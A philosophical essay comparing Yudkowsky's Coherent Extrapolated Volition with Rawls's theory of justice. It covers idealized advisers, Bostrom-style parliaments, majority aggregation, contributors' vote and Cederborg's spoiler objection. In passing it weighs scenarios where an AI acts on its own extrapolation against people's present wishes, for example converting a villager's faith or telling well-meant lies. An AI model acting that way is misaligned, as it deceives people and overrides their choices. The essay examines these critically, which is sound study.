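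Rawls allows others to decide for a person who can't decide for himself, such as a child or someone seriously ill. They should do what that person would accept once he was able to think. Rawls doesn't extend this to religion. He imagines two people of sound mind with different faiths, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's faith. Both would eventually hold their new beliefs sincerely. He says nobody may put them through it against their will, even though they would approve afterwards.

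CEV therefore settles the terms on which everybody lives using the kind of reasoning that Rawls reserved for one person's good, whereas he settled them using the original position. So objections to theories like the one in chapter VII may matter more for CEV than most objections to the veil of ignorance.

### The fully informed adviser

These theories say roughly that something is good for a person if they would want it when fully informed. This simple version has a flaw. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and wouldn't bother. Philosophers call this problem the conditional fallacy. Becoming fully informed removes some of the needs that the theory was supposed to identify.

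Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids it by turning the informed self into an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, quotes the passage, in which Railton takes an actual person, A, and produces A+ by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own psychology, circumstances and history. We ask A+ what he would want A to want, if he were in A's situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

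*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions work by Lin, who argues that a theory of welfare can do without idealized desires, and so without the adviser. That seems right for Fred, who already wants the diamond and wants box A only as a way to get it. But CEV needs some idealization, because it is also supposed to find out how people's deeper aims would change.

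Before Railton, Richard Brandt had proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Loeb (1995) quotes his description of it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, examines Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a job in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and the therapy might well remove this sort of aversion.

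Velleman objects that presenting the same fact in different ways can have different effects on what people want. The professor could read a table of house prices in Los Angeles or spend an afternoon looking round a small, expensive house. Both would inform him accurately, but he might take the job after one and refuse it after the other. If no presentation is the correct one, there may be no single answer to what he would want once fully informed.

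An AI extrapolating the villager's volition would also have to choose how to present information to her. It could tell her that most people who leave her church are content ten years later, or it could let her spend an evening with a woman who left and still misses the singing. If it did both, it would have to decide how much of each, and her wishes might depend on the mixture.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable". He argues that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can prevent them from experiencing another without bias. Suppose the adviser has to compare the villager's devout life with a sceptic's. Descriptions are not enough, so she must live both. If she lives as a sceptic first, she can't then find out what it is like never to have doubted. If she lives as a believer first,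 she will then be a sceptic who remembers believing, which is different from being one who never believed.

Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is amnesia. The adviser lives each life without any memory of the others, and gets all her memories back at the end. But he objects that by then she has an outlook of her own, and remembering a devout life from that outlook may be very unlike living it, so she may still be unable to judge it. He also worries that the experience might drive her insane. Or she might see the ordinary villager as someone might see themselves after severe brain damage, and decide that the villager would be better off dead, simply because she has experienced something so much better. A separate problem is that fully informed people change their minds over time, so the villager has many advisers who may contradict one another, and picking one seems arbitrary.

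*Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes Sobel's argument, replies that he requires a judge who never makes a mistake, and that no moral theory could pass such a test. In the discussion below it, a commenter compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, and easily judges whose day was better. Someone answers that being able to tell that one computer program will eventually stop does not give you a method that works for every program. Both comments seem correct. They suggest that Sobel's argument would do little to undermine a CEV that acted only on cases like Alice and Bob. The choice between keeping a faith and losing it is not such a case.

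Rosati, whose arguments Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review, doubts both that people have reason to listen to such an adviser and that one could exist. Rosati holds that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. For example, a man may freely point out other people's faults. To understand how this hurts them, his adviser must be able to feel for them. But if the man has no such sympathy, the adviser's wishes may not move him. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants them to. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind theories that define a person's good by their desires: the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

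In her other argument, Rosati questions whether the adviser could compare very different lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity also means choosing which tastes and feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to become the right kind of person for each, and Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would still have a personality that could favor one life over the other.

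*The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) compares Sobel's objection to the one Sandel made against Rawls. The comparison is a good one, even though Rawls and the full-information theorists seem to do opposite things. Sandel objected that the veil removes everything that makes the chooser a particular person. An adviser who has lived every possible life has the same problem, because she has been every kind of person and has no special reason to judge as any one of them.

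Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea of such an adviser is troublesome but not impossible. He notices that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. She might accept a theory that asked what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Such a theory would work for Fred and his boxes, and perhaps for most extrapolation at short distance. But Loeb objects to limiting the information to what the science of a person's own day has discovered, because the person's good would then depend, rather implausibly, on when they were born.

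Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with their present motives, and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in a thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among their motives, so the adviser can take them into account. Yudkowsky similarly extrapolates people as if they were more the people they wished they were. But the villager's ideal may be to doubt less. If so, extrapolating her ideals strengthens her faith while adding knowledge weakens it, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which should take priority.

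### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections also defeat CEV. To find out what humanity would want, an AI may first have to find out what each person would want. They call this Personal CEV, and it looks much like asking a fully informed adviser. They conclude that Personal CEV is just as vulnerable to the objection about contradictory advisers and to the worry that the extrapolated person would rather the real one were dead. The objections to amnesia also apply if the AI has to give someone the experience of many lives.

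They then suggest a solution adapted from a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This gives the contradictory advisers a way to reach a decision. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia or goes mad from remembering a thousand lives. The members may still look down on the person they represent, and Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the proposal doesn't clearly answer the objection about being better off dead.

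The parliament would make a poor definition of what is good for someone, because no member has lived all the other lives and they may all misjudge them. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that Personal CEV is "epistemic", a way for an AI to find out, reasonably accurately, what a person values, rather than a definition. Such a method can make mistakes and still be useful, whereas a single clear counterexample could refute Railton and Brandt, who wanted to define what is good for a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

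In his comment on the article, Yudkowsky adds a practical reason to be satisfied with this. If a philosophy student tells a chess programmer that the program should make wise and well-informed moves, the programmer can't use the advice. A definition of a winning position is much more useful, because the program can search for moves that lead to one, even if it can't search far enough to play perfectly. Yudkowsky wanted a description of people's volitions that a machine could approximate in the same way.

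The distinction helps against objections that demand perfection. If Personal CEV is only a way of finding out what a person values, an AI can say that it doesn't know how the villager's two possible lives compare, and leave the choice to her. A chess program can be approximately right because the rules determine who has won, but it is doubtful that anything similar determines what the villager values.

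The parliament's members also have to be chosen. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could lead to a vote by the mad. Sane members can be just as unrepresentative. Suppose the AI simulates a hundred versions of a villager, and ninety of them attend a university in the capital. Most of those ninety lose their faith and outvote the ten who stayed at home. The result depends largely on which lives the AI chose to simulate, and a different sample might have produced a devout majority.

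Mistakes also do more harm when an AI acts on them. The villager's life goes on as before if a philosopher's theory is wrong about her, but she may lose something she can't get back if an AI acts on a mistaken CEV. CEV is easier to defend as philosophy because it is an epistemic proposal, but an AI that might be wrong about what she values still needs some limit on what it may do to her.

### Background rules and a fixed floor

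Yudkowsky once considered such a limit. He hoped a CEV would choose a "small set of universal background rules" instead of optimizing every detail of people's lives, much as Rawls's institutions set the terms on which people live and leave the rest to them. The villager could do well under such rules. If one of them were that nobody can change another person's beliefs without their consent, she would have nothing to fear from an extrapolated self who had lost her faith.

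Yudkowsky then decided that he had been writing about two things, a good world to live in and a procedure for asking people what world they want. He took the background rules out of the procedure because they were complicated to build and were guesses that might be wrong. They mattered only if people wanted to live inside their own collective volition, and a procedure that worked properly could discover them anyway. Such rules are also easier to add later than to remove, and he thought they were too much fun to speculate about.

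The point about removing rules is strong, since a mistaken rule that works like a law of nature could last forever. But leaving the rules out is also risky. If the AI is left to discover them, the villager's protection depends on the AI extrapolating people correctly, and she needs protection most if it doesn't. Yudkowsky expected later people to be shocked that anyone had let a vote decide their inalienable rights, but he distrusted his own guesses about what those rights were. Rawls also had to guess, but he wrote his guess about basic liberties into the principles, so citizens could rely on it from the start.

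Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose fixing some limits in advance. Their workshop paper, *Position*, argues that developers should not train AI systems simply to match what people prefer. An AI should aim to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. It should refuse when it can't help without breaking one of these constraints. Within them, it can adapt to local customs and to disagreements that no outside standard settles, such as those between individualists and collectivists.

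Kazeev and Phan argue that almost any set of goals depends on accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends" and compare it to Rawls's primary goods. They think CEV already assumes accuracy and competence, because "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose them, but that it can conflict with the other two. Patients who are too confident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so an extrapolated humanity might approve of some well-meant lies. A CEV would then tell those lies, while an AI that kept to all four standards would not, whatever anyone's extrapolated self wanted.

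This would give the villager some protection, since the AI couldn't trick her out of her faith for her own good. Kazeev and Phan's examples of popular error include the rejection of evolution, so if her religion also rejects it and she asks, the AI will contradict her. But she can ignore the answer and keep her day of rest, which leaves her much freer than if the AI treated her as if she already agreed.

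The comparison with primary goods is weaker in other respects. Rawls's list begins with rights and liberties, and the floor contains none. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everybody alike, so a government could lawfully ban the villager's day of rest. They recognize that unjust laws are a separate problem, but it may be the main one for a religious minority. Also, not every goal depends on honesty. A swindler needs other people to be honest, but he would fail if he were honest himself.

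They also discuss the charge that the floor is a set of Western, post-Enlightenment values presented as neutral, which is much like Nagel's complaint about primary goods. They concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor is judged by something other than popular preference, as accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results. This makes it possible to check whether an AI meets the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard suits every way of life equally well. A community that puts courtesy above candour could reasonably say that the standard suits it less well than others.

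### Too narrow and too wide

CEV's wider scope does let it avoid one serious objection to Rawls. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a theory of justice must cover more than institutions, because people's personal choices also help determine how the worst off live. Rawls allows a talented surgeon to earn far more than a cleaner if this is the only way to get her to work in a hospital that the cleaner needs. Cohen asked why it should be the only way. If she believed in the principle she lives under, she might do the same work for less. Rawls's rules apply to the tax system and largely leave out her motives. Extrapolation includes her motives, so it can take into account whether she would still hold out for the money if she were more the person she wished she were.

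An AI that took this into account might do a lot of good, or it might start changing the surgeons themselves. Rawls's restriction would rule that out, because it leaves people a large area of life in which they can be greedy, devout or wrong without having to justify themselves to the state. CEV would leave them such an area only if their extrapolated selves would want one. CEV also faces objections from Velleman, Sobel and Rosati, which Rawls's principles of justice largely escape because they don't depend on anyone knowing what is best for a particular person.

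The damage those objections do to CEV depends on how much the AI adds to what people know. In the 2004 essay, distance and spread give the AI reasons for caution, but in the later restatement the imagined people know everything the AI knows. This makes them much more like Railton's A+, an adviser who, if Rosati is right, would have no personality left to base advice on.

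## From 2004: agreement between identical parties and agreement between different people

Suppose an AI could work out exactly what the villager and everyone else alive would want with full information. It would have several billion answers and still need to decide what to do. Rawls doesn't have this problem, because behind the veil his parties all reason alike and any one of them can choose for the rest. Extrapolation leaves people with their own aims, which may still conflict after any amount of learning and reflection.

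### How wishes add up

In 2004 Yudkowsky called the agreement he wanted "coherence". It depends on the number, strength, clarity and predictability of the wishes in favour, and on how many people actively disagree, although muddled opponents count for less. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. A tenth of humanity might therefore be enough to stop the AI from abolishing winter, while nine tenths might be too few for it to move everybody to the Moon.

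Yudkowsky expects people's wishes to add up, partly because mutual hatreds cancel out, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians or India and Pakistan. Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser, because both men loved everyone. He also thinks that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, which extrapolation would reduce. But hatreds cancel out only when two groups of similar size hate each other. If nearly everyone hates the same small minority, their hatred adds up, and the minority is too small to cancel it.

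The rules of coherence would have given such a minority some protection, because a few strong objections could block a great deal. When Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the first version, he was worried that nobody could get rid of compromise if doing so required a compromise. He thought people should therefore have to compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, so a side that won by enough should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. That makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets a large majority rewrite the procedure at a minority's expense.

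### Eighty against twenty

Yudkowsky saw this danger, and asks what would happen if only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% are too selfish to vote themselves into hell, but they might vote for a rule letting anyone do what they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent conscious minds and torturing them. The rule harms none of the voters and bothers only the 20% who care about fairness, so it passes. The 80% might then vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure, or to make sure those people grew up selfish too.

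He calls this "a real possibility" but chooses not to add a rule against it, because the rule would make the first version more complicated and might forbid something that made more sense than he realized.

Christian Rovner, who also objected to coercion, told Yudkowsky that this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believes in inalienable rights, which nobody may violate whatever anyone else thinks. But an AI, he said, can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it "isn't recorded anywhere else". If most extrapolated people don't believe in it, that majority may win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered that it should have power only over the minority themselves. Yudkowsky said that this is already a particular political system, and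 that programmers who built it in would be choosing it for everyone.

This reply explains where an AI would learn about rights, but it doesn't follow that the AI should count how many people believe in each one. A right is supposed to hold against a majority, so most people rejecting it is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. Judges also learned about freedom of speech from other people, but they don't decide claims to it by popular vote. Rovner's answer doesn't fit the example very well either, because the minds who need the right are not the people claiming it.

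### The dam

In a simpler case, the people who lose can vote. A hundred people are deciding whether to build a dam. It would give 80 of them cheaper electricity, worth one unit each, and flood the fields of the other 20, who would lose ten units each.

A headcount approves the dam by 80 to 20. The average person, however, loses by it:

(80 × 1 − 20 × 10) / 100 = −1.2

Someone who cares most about the worst off also rejects the dam, because without it nobody loses ten units. The rule of coherence would probably block it too, since the farmers have much stronger wishes than the people who want cheaper electricity.

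Now suppose the farmers would lose only three units each. The headcount hasn't changed, but the average is now (80 − 60) / 100, or +0.2, so a person who goes by the average approves the dam. A person who goes by the worst off still rejects it. (Rawls himself compares whole systems of institutions by the primary goods they provide, and would not assess a single dam in units of satisfaction. The example borrows only his concern for the worst off.)

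This is roughly what divided Rawls from Harsanyi, the economist with the thin veil. They disagreed about how a party should choose when he doesn't know whether he owns a field. *Original Position Arguments*, an article on the dispute, explains that Harsanyi gave every outcome an equal probability and maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the results. A party would then see an 80% chance of gaining one unit and a 20% chance of losing three, which is an expected gain of 0.2. That is also the average gain for the whole group, so this way of choosing always favours the rule with the highest average utility.

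Rawls denied that the parties had any objective reason to think they were equally likely to be anyone. Without reliable probabilities, and with their whole lives at stake, he thought it reasonable for them to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a fortune, because a car might hit him. Rawls agreed that maximin was a bad rule for most decisions, but he thought it suited the choice made in the original position.

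There is also a gap in Rawls's concern for the worst off. A principle that considers only them gives no reason to prefer a rule that helps everyone else and leaves them as they were. Later philosophers have tried to fill this gap, and *Original Position Arguments* describes a version that compares the second worst off whenever the worst off do equally well.

More decision theory might not settle the dispute. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two devices represent different moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, since he adds up everyone's utility without regard to whose it is, while Rawls's refusal to assign chances expresses autonomy and reciprocity. This seems right, because Harsanyi's chooser would accept a farmer's ruin if enough other people gained from it, whereas Rawls wanted principles that the farmer himself could accept.

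None of this matters to the people in an extrapolation without a veil, because they know who they are. Suppose Fred owns no field. His worst and expected outcomes from the dam are both a gain of one unit, so he should vote for it under either maximin or expected utility. A farmer should vote against it under either rule. Fred may still oppose the dam because he cares about the farmers, but that has nothing to do with choosing under uncertainty.

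Like Harsanyi, though, the AI needs a way to compare how much different people gain or lose before it can combine their votes. Yudkowsky mentions stronger emotions and more settled philosophy, but he doesn't say how to measure either on a common scale. An excitable man who wants cheap electricity could count for more than a farmer who takes bad news calmly.

### Minds that no voter could be

A veil would protect the farmers, since any party might turn out to own a field. But if it covers only the voters, it would not protect the minds that the 80% want to be free to torture, because no voter could turn out to be one of them. The rule would give each voter an extra freedom with no risk of being tortured. Their only reason to reject it would be that they might turn out to be among the 20% who care, which reflects the onlookers' distress but not the victims' pain.

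Suppose instead that the veil also covers the created minds. If a hundred voters would create 900 of them, each party has a 90% chance of being tortured. Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's chooser would both reject the rule. The result therefore depends on whom the veil covers, which somebody has to decide before the parties start reasoning.

Covering the created minds also raises a puzzle. They will exist only if the rule passes, so a party who votes against it is partly voting on whether she will exist. She would surely prefer not existing to endless torture, but it is harder to say what she should prefer if the created minds would have dull or short lives.

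Rawls can answer part of this without relying on the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his principles hold for everyone who has two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. A created mind with both powers would be owed justice however it came to exist, though one that could suffer but not understand justice would not be.

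### Dennis and the deleted names

Yudkowsky does use something like a veil to deal with Dennis, who claims to own the world. He deletes people's names from their advice, so even a completely selfish adviser can't say "give it to me" and would tell the designer not to listen to people like Dennis.

The al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment reach a similar restriction on their own. One suggests that they imagine an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, work out what advice would stop him from ruining the future of Islam, and follow that advice themselves. Another proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but a third points out that he would never take that advice. The only advice he might accept is advice he would also want the programmers to follow.

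Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a wiser version of himself. In case that version still had the same faults, they would tell him to extrapolate everyone else in the world too, since they couldn't persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want the extrapolation to go far enough for the rest to accept Islam. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, and each side could accept it in the hope of being proved right.

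Deleting names is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's generality condition than to the veil. Under this condition, principles may contain no proper names and no "rigged definite descriptions". Rawls needs the second restriction because Dennis could leave out his name and propose that the world should belong to the heaviest man in Dayton, Ohio. Rawls also has the veil, behind which Dennis wouldn't know his weight or where he lives, whereas Yudkowsky's advisers know everything about themselves.

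In a comment below Yudkowsky's later restatement of CEV, a reader imagines several people arguing over whose wishes the AI should count. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted in proportion to their present influence. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have lived in future generations. Carol and Evelyn have each proposed a rule that suits them without naming anyone. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

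Yudkowsky also guards against this sort of tailoring by asking people to agree on the procedure before anybody knows what it will produce. In the restatement he compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would hate an AI to be programmed with the other's figure, and both would dislike a figure halfway between, but they could agree to program it with good rules for weighing evidence and let it find the answer. Similarly, Alice has few arguments to offer Carol for extrapolating only Alice, because Carol has no reason to expect Alice's extrapolated wishes to be closer to her own than anyone else's are. Extrapolating everyone is therefore the obvious option for them to agree on.

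The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because both physicists believe there is a single mass to find, whereas Yudkowsky concedes that different people may not be asking the same moral question. People also differ in how well they can predict the result of extrapolation, while everyone behind Rawls's veil is equally ignorant. An elder who has watched three generations of educated young people leave his church can guess which way the extrapolation will go, so he has good reason to hold out for a different procedure.

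Agreement between different people also doesn't last. Yudkowsky suggests setting up ways for people to commit now, so that whoever controls the AI later still has to run CEV. Rawls doesn't need this because he can stipulate that his parties will keep their agreement.

### Putting a veil inside

A commenter in an online discussion of CEV proposed putting the extrapolated people behind a veil of ignorance too. The commenter was replying to a worry that CEV might not include equal rights for women, or any rights for gay people, because most people alive today do not believe in them. Behind a veil, a man would have about a 50% chance of being a woman and some chance of being gay. The commenter thought that people put their own welfare first and would not risk being denied rights.

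Others answered that people who believe in a traditional order don't think of it as a risk. A man who thinks God made women to obey their husbands may believe that he would be happier obeying if he were a woman. He could sincerely accept a 50% chance of being a woman; some women have themselves opposed votes for women. The proposer suggested that the AI could build a simulated society to people's specifications and let them live in it in randomly chosen roles, for days or years at a time, until they stopped changing their minds. That would probably convert many husbands, but it might convert some people only by wearing them down.

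It is hard to decide how much the veil should hide. If it hides only a man's sex, he still has the beliefs that make him content with the arrangement. Rawls's veil would hide those beliefs too, but then the AI has nothing of the man's own volition left to extrapolate and might as well compute the original position.

Another commenter pointed out that a large majority might wish for a future without gay people. No veil could prevent this, because nobody risks being gay in such a future. This reverses the puzzle about the created minds, since the majority would be removing people the veil was meant to protect rather than creating victims who were never behind it.

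### A vote for the contributors

In the later restatement, Yudkowsky gives minorities more influence than a headcount would. He borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which each person's delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues that person cares about most. He expects this would let a small group that cared strongly about animals protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI.

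A parliament doesn't help if the majority also care strongly. He returns to the case of the selfish majority with worse numbers, where 90% of extrapolated humanity want a world in which they have rights but may create and hurt artificial people. They enjoy being personal "God-Emperors" so much that they outweigh the other 10% even in the parliament.

His repair is to give a vote to the people who contributed to the project. The AI first extrapolates everyone, without letting the extrapolated people adjust their wishes to pass the vote. It then extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of anyone that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this second result too, and if they reject it,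 the AI shuts down.

Yudkowsky wants the contributors to ask only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so the AI removes any hope of getting something better by voting no. He sees poetic justice in the second round, because someone who would ignore other people's wishes if he had the power can't complain when people who do have it ignore his. Rawls similarly thought an intolerant sect has no right to complain of intolerance, but he said others should restrict its freedom only when they have good reason to think their own security is in danger. Yudkowsky's second extrapolation leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes, whether or not those parts are dangerous.

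The repair works if the contributors are among the 10%. Yudkowsky thinks his readers are unusually likely to be in that group, and he may be right, but the procedure doesn't ensure it. If the contributors would also enjoy being God-Emperors, they will approve the first result.

The vote is also the opposite of Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the contributors vote as contributors, and a rich man who paid for most of the computers gets most of the votes. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. That is a good argument for letting the contributors switch it off, but it is less clear why their share of the vote should depend on how much they gave, since someone who gave nothing will live in the same future.

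### One troll in a hundred

A parliament also needs a rule for what happens if its members can't agree, because that determines how much each can demand. In Bostrom's original proposal, they bargain as if a randomly chosen member would otherwise become dictator. This seems fair, since everyone has the same chance of being chosen. It also resembles Harsanyi's veil, except that each member has an equal chance of living under anyone's rule rather than of being anyone.

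In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to his restatement accepting a serious objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people are spoilers, who sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an ordinary person's rule is worth 1, a spoiler's is worth −100. The random dictator is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

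to everybody else. Having nothing at all is worth 0, which is slightly better. The spoilers can therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell, and the other 99% would be rational to agree. With 1% of spoilers, this happens as soon as hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes a few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. The parliament's delegates must negotiate as if a lottery might pick a dictator, though this never happens. To avoid a small chance of the worst punishment, the heretics' delegates vote for a lesser one. The lesser punishment could still be almost unimaginably cruel, as long as the AI can think of something much worse. Dropping the imaginary lottery would not be enough, since any narrow majority could then do whatever it liked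 to everyone else.

Rawls rules out both problems in advance. His parties do not know whether they are fanatics, so none of them can use a threat to get better terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also feel no "rancor" towards one another, and his principles limit which desires have any claim to satisfaction. A wish to torture heretics gets no weight, however strong it is. An AI that extrapolates actual people can't assume that none of them are cruel. It relies on cruelty disappearing as they learn more and become the people they wish they were, but a sincere fanatic may wish to be more fanatical.

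Cederborg proposes a rule that would stop the fanatics from bargaining with Steve's punishment. Under this rule, the AI should ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The rule protects Steve without requiring him to outvote anyone, rather like one of Rawls's basic liberties.

The exception for well-being is dangerous because an inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls would say he is deeply concerned for their well-being. The AI would have to decide that he is wrong about souls, or that his kind of concern doesn't count. Cederborg's rule also covers only the people the AI extrapolates, so it gives no say to minds created later.

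Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI which does what a group wants is likely to be bad for an individual, because billions of others decide which preferences about him count. A democracy without rights has the same defect, but people usually respond by adding rights. Yudkowsky replied that the flaw is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

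### Reasoning alone

If Rawls's parties all think alike, the original position is really one person thinking, and a philosopher can do that at a desk. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas found this inadequate. He holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. That agreement is also hypothetical, but Habermas wants people to actually hold the discussion.

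An essay in Boston Review argues that people have to talk to others to judge reliably what those others could accept, and that those affected by a law may work out what they need from it only by arguing about it in public. If only men drafted a country's employment laws, they might treat pregnancy as an illness and never notice a problem. So an agreement that people actually reach under good conditions is evidence, though not proof, of what everyone would accept under ideal ones.

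CEV does better than the original position on this point. Yudkowsky didn't want an AI to extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", so the simulated people grow up together. If the models are accurate, the simulated women will explain pregnancy to the simulated men.

The AI would still have to choose the conditions of the discussion. Boston Review describes the same difficulty in Habermas's own theory. Suppose people disagree about whether a law against hate speech would make public debate more or less democratic. Habermas's theory requires them to settle this by democratic debate, but they can't tell whether their debate is democratic enough until they have settled it. The simulated people would have this problem too, along with others that no real debate has, because somebody must decide who meets whom, in what order, and whether bullies get to speak. Yudkowsky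 would exclude bad influences according to people's extrapolated wishes, but those wishes come out of the same conversations.

Habermas also objected that citizens of Rawls's just society can't think of their constitution "as a project", because a philosopher has already worked out the fundamental principles and they have no occasion to found anything themselves. A Rawlsian could reply that citizens may reject the philosopher's argument and amend the constitution. People living under a CEV could not do the same while it was still acting on what their models had agreed. They would have taken no part in the models' discussion, and they would have to wait until the AI judged them ready to vote directly.

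### Who is left out

Rawls's theory applies most easily to adults who can cooperate. He includes later generations by having the parties assume that earlier ones followed the same principles, and he includes children because they have the moral powers at least potentially. Critics have long objected that the theory leaves out animals and some people with severe mental disabilities. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he placed the duty to avoid it outside his theory of justice.

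CEV includes all living humans, whatever their abilities. In the restatement, Yudkowsky mentions very young children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients who might be revived. He leaves out other mammals, intelligent aliens and the dead.

He leaves out animals because including them might be a mistake, their extrapolated wishes might be horrible, and people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. If nearly everyone would come to think that animals should have a say, the extrapolation will reflect this and can give them one. He admits that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, since including everyone else might also be a mistake and their wishes might also be horrible.

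He then gives a political argument for including everybody but not animals in CEV. Mammals don't sponsor the project and won't get angry with people who try to take over the world. The dead can't object either. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the AI leaves him out. Choosing whom to include this way is a sensible way to avoid a fight, but it assigns influence according to who can cause trouble, which is what Rawls meant by threat advantage.

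It also fails to explain why infants and uncontacted tribes are included. Yudkowsky gives other reasons for including them: it would be more of a "jerk thing" to ignore powerless people who are alive, they will be present in the future that the AI creates, and their relatives might take offence. The first two reasons also apply to chimpanzees. So the objection about excluded beings is at least as strong against CEV as against Rawls, though CEV has a better way of correcting the mistake, because every person who would come to care about a cow has a vote even though the cow doesn't.

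The created minds are worse off than the cow, because they don't exist yet. If they would suffer greatly and few people would care, the basic procedure doesn't protect them. Yudkowsky's repair protects them only if the contributors care.

### Whether values converge

All this assumes that people's wishes would converge enough for the AI to act on them. Yudkowsky never treated that as certain. The extrapolation might show that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense.

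*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique, fixed target. It distinguishes choosing a target from finding out what people want and from dealing with a target that changes over time. CEV addresses the last two problems directly, by modelling people and by leaving options open where they haven't made up their minds. It was also supposed to make choosing a target easier, but choosing one definition of extrapolation over another is still choosing a target.

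Sekatskaya points out that lasting disagreement among moral philosophers doesn't prove that there are no correct values. Each rival theory could supply an internally consistent list of values, and one of the lists might be right. She adds that nobody can rely on such a list existing. For CEV, the rival lists are a problem even if one of them is right. A consistent utilitarian and a consistent Kantian could both keep their views after any amount of reflection, and the AI would then have to find what they share or take sides.

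Others prefer not to look for a single answer. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish, but they do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge. They would let users and communities choose their own aims, with many centres of oversight. Kazeev and Phan likewise defer to pluralism once an AI meets their four standards, and criticize CEV for being "volitional all the way down". Pluralism avoids having to predict humanity's final values, but it does not settle what should happen when the villager's community wants to keep its children and one of the children wants to leave, a dispute that needs a rule applying to both sides.

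Rawls expected even reasonable, unselfish people to go on disagreeing about religion and morality because of what he called the "burdens of judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include people's limited knowledge and reasoning and their very different experiences of life. Extrapolation would lighten some of these burdens, since Fred would know more and reason better. Rawls's explanation of why real people disagree therefore doesn't prove that extrapolated people would. But even after growing up farther together, Fred and the villager would still have different early experiences, his on an island and the villager's in a village.

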